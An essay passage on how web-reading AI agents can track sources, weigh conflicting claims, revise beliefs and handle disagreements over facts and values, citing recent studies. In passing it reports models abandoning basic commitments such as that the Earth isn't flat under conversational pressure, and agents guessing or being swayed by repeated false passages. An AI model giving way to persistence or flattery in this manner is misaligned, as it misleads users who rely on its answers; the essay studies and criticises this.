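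A designer can combine these responses, and some recent systems do so outside the model's weights. *Hindsight is 20/20* (2025) describes an agent memory that stores opinions separately from facts and gives each opinion a date and a level of confidence. The agent in *CauProphet* (2026) adds up evidence about what causes what, but it counts at most one claim per source episode and keeps findings under different conditions separate. Rereading a page would therefore not add evidence, though reposts of that page on three other websites would probably still count as three more episodes.

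*Provenance-Enhanced Statements in Knowledge Graphs* (2026) groups statements that share a source into "cognitive worlds", and inference stays inside each world. A designer can let accepted facts into a world or keep them out. Neither setting quite suits the religious community, which accepts most of the geologists' facts but rejects a few. Somebody would have to sort the facts it accepts from those it rejects, as with Cyc's microtheory for *Dracula*.

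### The argument for an explicit mechanism

The case for building something like this into any agent that reads the open web has four premises:

1. The agent will meet accounts that contradict one another and its own beliefs.
2. To answer or act, it must treat them in some way.
3. If that treatment is left implicit, it will depend on irrelevant features, such as the order of the pages or how often a claim appears.
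4. An explicit record of each claim's source, context and standing (how far the agent accepts it) reduces this dependence.

So the agent needs an explicit mechanism for handling rival accounts.

The first premise is safe to accept, but most contradictions online are fairly mundane. In *DRAGged into Conflicts*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) collected 458 queries from datasets likely to produce disagreement and had experts read the search results. The sources gave incompatible answers in 182 cases, of which 115 involved differing opinions or research findings, 62 came from outdated pages, and only five came from misinformation. An agent that looks up opening hours therefore needs a rule about dates but has little use for one about worldviews. The argument applies mainly to agents that take questions on any subject.

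The second premise is hard to deny, because ignoring one account or declining to answer is also a way of handling the conflict. The other two premises need more testing.

### Will better training be enough?

If training can teach a model to ignore repetition, the third premise fails. In *EchoSpec*, Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) tried to teach this to agents that search 21 million Wikipedia passages. An agent could search up to four times and saw three passages each time. The researchers added paraphrased copies of a false claim and left the passage with the right answer in place.

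Eight copies overturned 58% to 73% of the answers that agents had got right. Bigger models did no better. The rate was 61% for a model with 7 billion parameters and 63% for one with 32 billion from the same family. The copies filled the top search results, and agents stopped searching once a passage stated an answer. In three agents that the researchers examined more closely, eight copies overturned 25% to 34% of right answers when the agent had found the original passage, and 70% to 85% when it hadn't. Much of the damage therefore came from agents not finding the original. This can't explain all of it, since repetition also swayed the models that Schuster and colleagues tested, which had both versions in front of them.

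Ordinary training made the agent more prone to guess, because it gave a wrong answer and "I don't know" the same score. Yang and colleagues instead gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer if the agent had found the original passage, 0 for declining a question it could have answered, and −λ for a wrong answer. If the agent has found the passage and its answer has probability p of being right, the average reward for answering is p − λ(1 − p), which is better than declining when p is greater than λ/(1 + λ). With λ = 1 the agent should answer only if it is more likely right than wrong, and with λ = 3 only if it is at least 75% sure.

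The researchers first trained the agents on examples of searching past the copies, then applied this reward. Eight copies now overturned only 29% to 31% of right answers, a large improvement. The models trained this way had at most 8 billion parameters, and the leading models of late 2026 are far more capable. But the training depended on an explicit record of which passage was the original for every question, and the open web doesn't come with that label. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) notes that the training signals in other recent work on search agents don't explicitly assess whether sources are independent.

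Conversation can have a similar effect. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tested eight models from October 2025 and eight successors from February 2026 on five basic propositions, such as that the Earth isn't flat. In some conversations, models reversed or suspended these commitments although nobody had offered specific evidence against them. Some newer models held out for longer. The researchers were looking for such conversations, so the result doesn't show how often this happens in normal use.

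The third premise is therefore true of many current systems, but only as a tendency that training can weaken. It may be possible to train a model so well that copies have no effect on it, but a developer would have to test the model on each subject to know.

### When explicit records fail

An explicit mechanism can rely on the wrong source or choose the wrong context. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (Singh, 2026) presents a memory called Nous that stores a probability for each possible value of a fact, such as a person's employer, and updates those probabilities with Bayes' rule. Nous estimates how reliable a statement is from its wording, so "definitely" counts for more than "I think". The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The first row comes from existing test conversations, without the reliability estimates. The other rows come from scenarios that Singh constructed.

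| Test | Nous | Newest claim wins | A language model reads all the statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversations | 70 | 72 | not tested |
| Conflicting statements, where confident speakers are right | 100 | 67 | 90 |
| Conflicting statements, where confident speakers are wrong | 0 | 42 | 17 |

Explicit beliefs made no real difference in ordinary conversations, which contain few contradictions. They helped a great deal when the reliability estimates were good, but Nous was wrong every time when the estimates were backwards.

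Because anyone can write "confirmed", Singh then limited how much each statement could be trusted according to the channel it came through. With this cap, fifty false statements from a low-trust channel couldn't overturn a belief that rested on four trusted ones, whereas they always overturned it in a memory that kept the newest claim or followed the majority. But the cap also reduced accuracy from 100% to 54% when true corrections arrived through a low-trust channel.

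Both results follow from the arithmetic. Suppose a fact has two possible values and a report has reliability r. The report multiplies the odds of the value it supports by r/(1 − r). At r = 0.5 this is 1, so reports don't change the belief, however many there are. At r = 0.2 it is 1/4, so each report makes its own claim less likely. This is reasonable if the channel's reports are usually false, but if the channel is merely obscure, each correction makes the agent more confident in its mistake.

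The cap also failed completely when a trusted tool passed the false statement on. To prevent this, the agent has to trace a claim to its origin, which Singh describes as necessary but did not implement. *LaunderBench* (2026) distinguishes testimony, which comes from a source that established the fact directly, from hearsay, which has passed through someone who didn't. Under its rules, an agent with testimony may say who reported the claim, but an agent with hearsay may only make a hedged statement, even if it has found a dozen mentions that all go back to one blog post.

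*Truth for Believable AI* (2026) describes a system that records whether a claim came from the model's weights, a document store, a derivation or the user, and this limits how firmly the system may assert it. These labels are easier to get right than some others because the program can track where each claim came from instead of guessing. But the two pages about the age of the Earth could both come from the document store, and they would then get the same label.

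Misjudging the type of conflict between sources can do as much harm as trusting the wrong source. Cattan and colleagues say an answer should summarize the views neutrally when opinions differ, use the newest figure when a page is out of date, and disregard sources that are wrong. An agent that treated the Earth's age as a matter of opinion would wrongly give a neutral summary, even if its sources were well labeled. Telling models to reason about the type of conflict before answering improved their responses substantially, but left much room for improvement.

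So the fourth premise holds as long as the records are roughly right. When they are wrong, the agent makes the same mistake consistently. An engineer can at least find that mistake, because Nous logs every change to a belief along with the text that caused it, whereas a model's weights contain no such log.

### Does the mechanism have to be a module?

The argument does not require a separate worldview module. *Towards a Category-theoretic Comparative Framework for Artificial General Intelligence* (de los Riscos, Corbacho and Arbib, 2026) separates an architecture's parts and connections from the way it organizes knowledge. Its example is a doctor who observes, decides, acts and evaluates in the same way for years, while learning that what looked like one disease is really two. An agent could likewise keep its existing components and start recording sources.

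A language-model agent can do this in plain text. The agent in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) keeps a short statement of its current probability for an event, the evidence on each side and the questions still open, and rewrites it after each search. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose putting the distinction into the training data. Most text would be converted to the form "someone claimed x", with the author and date, and the model would estimate separately whether x is true. They specify what this conversion must achieve but give no finished algorithm for it. The distinction would be both explicit and learned in training, so the two options overlap.

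In *Concepts is All You Need*, Voss and Jovanović (2023) go further and oppose modular designs. They accept that modularity is generally good engineering and that separate components can process sights and sounds. But they argue that context, memory, inference, learning and action interact constantly in a general intelligence, so all of them should work on one fast, shared graph of knowledge. Sukhobokov and colleagues took their list of functions partly from this paper but gave almost every function its own module.

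Voss and Jovanović support their design, Aigo, with a test in which systems learned 419 simple facts and answered 737 questions about them. Aigo scored 89%, Claude 2 scored 35%, and GPT-4 couldn't complete the test. Both language models are long out of date. More importantly, neither was a modular cognitive architecture, so the result is not evidence about whether modules are a mistake.

The usual defense of modularity is that one can change a part without disturbing the rest. *Atomic Units of X* (2026) traces the idea to Herbert Simon, who argued that complex systems adapt more easily when they consist of fairly stable, nearly separate parts. *A Cortically Inspired Architecture for Modular Perceptual AI* (2026) draws on the brain to argue that a modular system can learn a new task with less risk of losing an old one. *Beyond Monolithic Models* (2026) describes non-modular design with an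 engineers' slogan, "Changing Anything Changes Everything". This complaint has some support, since language models trained on a single false claim became worse at telling real things from fictional ones.

Modules may also form without a designer. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that modularity could be a general principle of how intelligent systems organize themselves. This poses a problem for Voss's position, but it doesn't help an engineer who wants to correct a belief about the Earth directly in the store.

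These defenses work best for parts that have little to do with one another, such as vision and motor control. But Voss is right that the planner, the learner and the part that talks to users all need the same worldview. A shared store can still have strict rules about labels, and there is a strong engineering argument for them. *The Observer-Situation Lattice* (2026) describes an agent that combines a shared store with such rules. Its separate modules for perception, planning and action all use one store, which sorts beliefs by observer and situation and checks for contradictions across the whole system. GLAIR's Knowledge Layer works in much the same way, and seems a better model for handling rival worldviews than a separate module for them.

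### Choosing a base worldview

Whichever design an agent uses, it needs a default account of the world for questions that don't ask about a particular community. Sukhobokov and colleagues choose science. The best reason for this choice is that scientific claims can be tested and shown to be wrong, and people who disagree about religion can run the tests together. The agent's work also depends on predictions about bridges, ovens and medicines, and members of the religious community rely on the same physics when they cross a bridge.

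This is a reason to trust methods of checking, and only indirectly to trust institutions. Schuster and colleagues generally favor institutional trust, but point out that interest groups can capture institutions, that marginalized individuals are sometimes more credible than the official view, and that no ranking of sources is perfect for all contexts. "Believe government agencies" would be a much worse standard to build into an agent than science.

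The main objection to a module that discards whatever strongly contradicts its worldview is dogmatism. Such a module would have kept Lord Kelvin's figure for the Earth's age. Suppose an agent in 1900 gives odds of 1,000 to 1 in favor of that figure, and each independent laboratory result is ten times as likely if the Earth is much older. After three results the odds are even, and after four they are 10 to 1 for the older Earth. An agent that discards each result stays at 1,000 to 1, however many it reads.

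Some resistance to changing beliefs is still useful. Sokol and colleagues describe core beliefs as a stable background that makes learning possible, and distinguish three properties that are easily confused. Certainty is how strongly the agent holds a belief. Centrality is how much else would have to change if the belief were false. A foundational belief, such as elementary arithmetic, helps determine what counts as evidence. The age of the Earth is central, because much of geology and biology would have to change with it, but it isn't foundational. The agent should therefore require a lot of evidence before changing the figure, and keep contrary results so that they can add up. It should not treat a user's flattery or persistence as evidence.

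### When the conflict is about values

More evidence can eventually settle the Earth's age, but it may never settle whether a town should open its shops on a holy day, even if everyone agrees on the likely sales and how many people would have to work. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) explains that reasonable people may disagree partly about which facts matter, and argues that AI systems should keep such disagreements visible. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) likewise says pluralistic alignment rests on the premise that there is no one "correct" set of human values for AI to adopt.

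*Measuring the Machine* (2026) distinguishes pluralism, the view that several conflicting values can be legitimate, from relativism, which denies that people can share any standards. A pluralist agent can still judge some answers better than others. For example, it can hold that both rest and prosperity matter and reject a plan that achieves neither.

Some writers extend pluralism to knowledge. *Equity Bias* (2026) argues that AI should embrace multiple ways of knowing, and rejects "the myth of objectivity". This is good advice if it means that geologists should listen to people whose families have farmed a valley for generations, since they may know things about its floods that no survey recorded. But it should not mean giving rival claims about the Earth's age equal standing.

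*AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (2026) raises a harder criticism, that a system can offer many answers and still force them all into one fixed set of categories. The 2024 proposal does something like this when it judges every religion as a scientific theory, and adding more religions to the store wouldn't help. *AI Pluralism* therefore also asks who has authority over the categories, the evidence and any appeal. *A World of Views* (2014) imagined worldviews built from replaceable modules and open to exchange with their rivals. This would let a tradition change its own description, but it would also allow the 6,000-year figure to return unless something else excluded it.

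Many questions mix the two kinds of conflict. If a user asks whether a school should teach that the Earth is 6,000 years old, the agent can say that the figure is false, then set out the disagreements over parents' authority, the purpose of schools, and respect for a minority. An agent that has to act must also choose what to do. A delivery robot, for example, has to decide whether to bring a parcel on a holy day, and the sensible course is to ask the customer.

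### How people revise inconsistent beliefs

People who work with an agent will expect it to change its mind in ways they can follow. *How Do People Revise Inconsistent Beliefs?* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2025) compares how people revise their beliefs with the formal principle that one should give up as little as possible. In a typical problem, participants accept that worried people find it hard to concentrate and that, say, Anna is worried, then learn that Anna is concentrating well. They could drop the belief that Anna is worried or change the general rule.

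| Task | Participants | Non-minimal revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the inconsistency | 62 | 83% |
| Revise the beliefs after reading an explanation | 60 | 86% |
| The same, with general rules split into statements about individual cases | 60 | 67% |

Most people changed the rule, usually by thinking of an exception, for example that some people cope well with worry. The researchers counted this as non-minimal because a rule carries more information than a single fact. They acknowledge that this isn't the classical definition, and that a standard formal method would accept a change to either the rule or the fact. The 83% and 86% therefore don't show that people break the formal rules.

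The last task is a better test because the researchers counted how many statements people changed. Participants changed between two and three on average when one change would have restored consistency. But the extra changes could be reasonable. Participants had read an explanation, supposedly from a trustworthy source, of why the rule might fail, and if coping skills help Anna, they probably help other people too. Someone who revises several statements for that reason is learning from the explanation as well as from the news about Anna.

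The studies also leave out the decision that matters most on the web, which is whether to accept a claim at all. Vasileiou and colleagues designed the problems so that participants would accept the new information, so the results don't show when people think an agent should refuse a claim. *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision* (2026) points out that the AGM postulates describe rational revision, so real cases may depart from them. Even if most people revise their beliefs in a certain way, that is weak evidence that the resulting beliefs are true.

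However, it is good evidence about what people will say, and Vasileiou and colleagues recommend explanation-based revision for systems that model human reasoning, such as an agent that represents the religious community's beliefs. If this agent adds a fossil dated at 100 million years to its model of the community, GLAIR's logic would let it infer that the community considers the dating methods unreliable. A real member may be more likely to accept the methods in general and add an exception, for instance that atoms decayed faster during the Flood.
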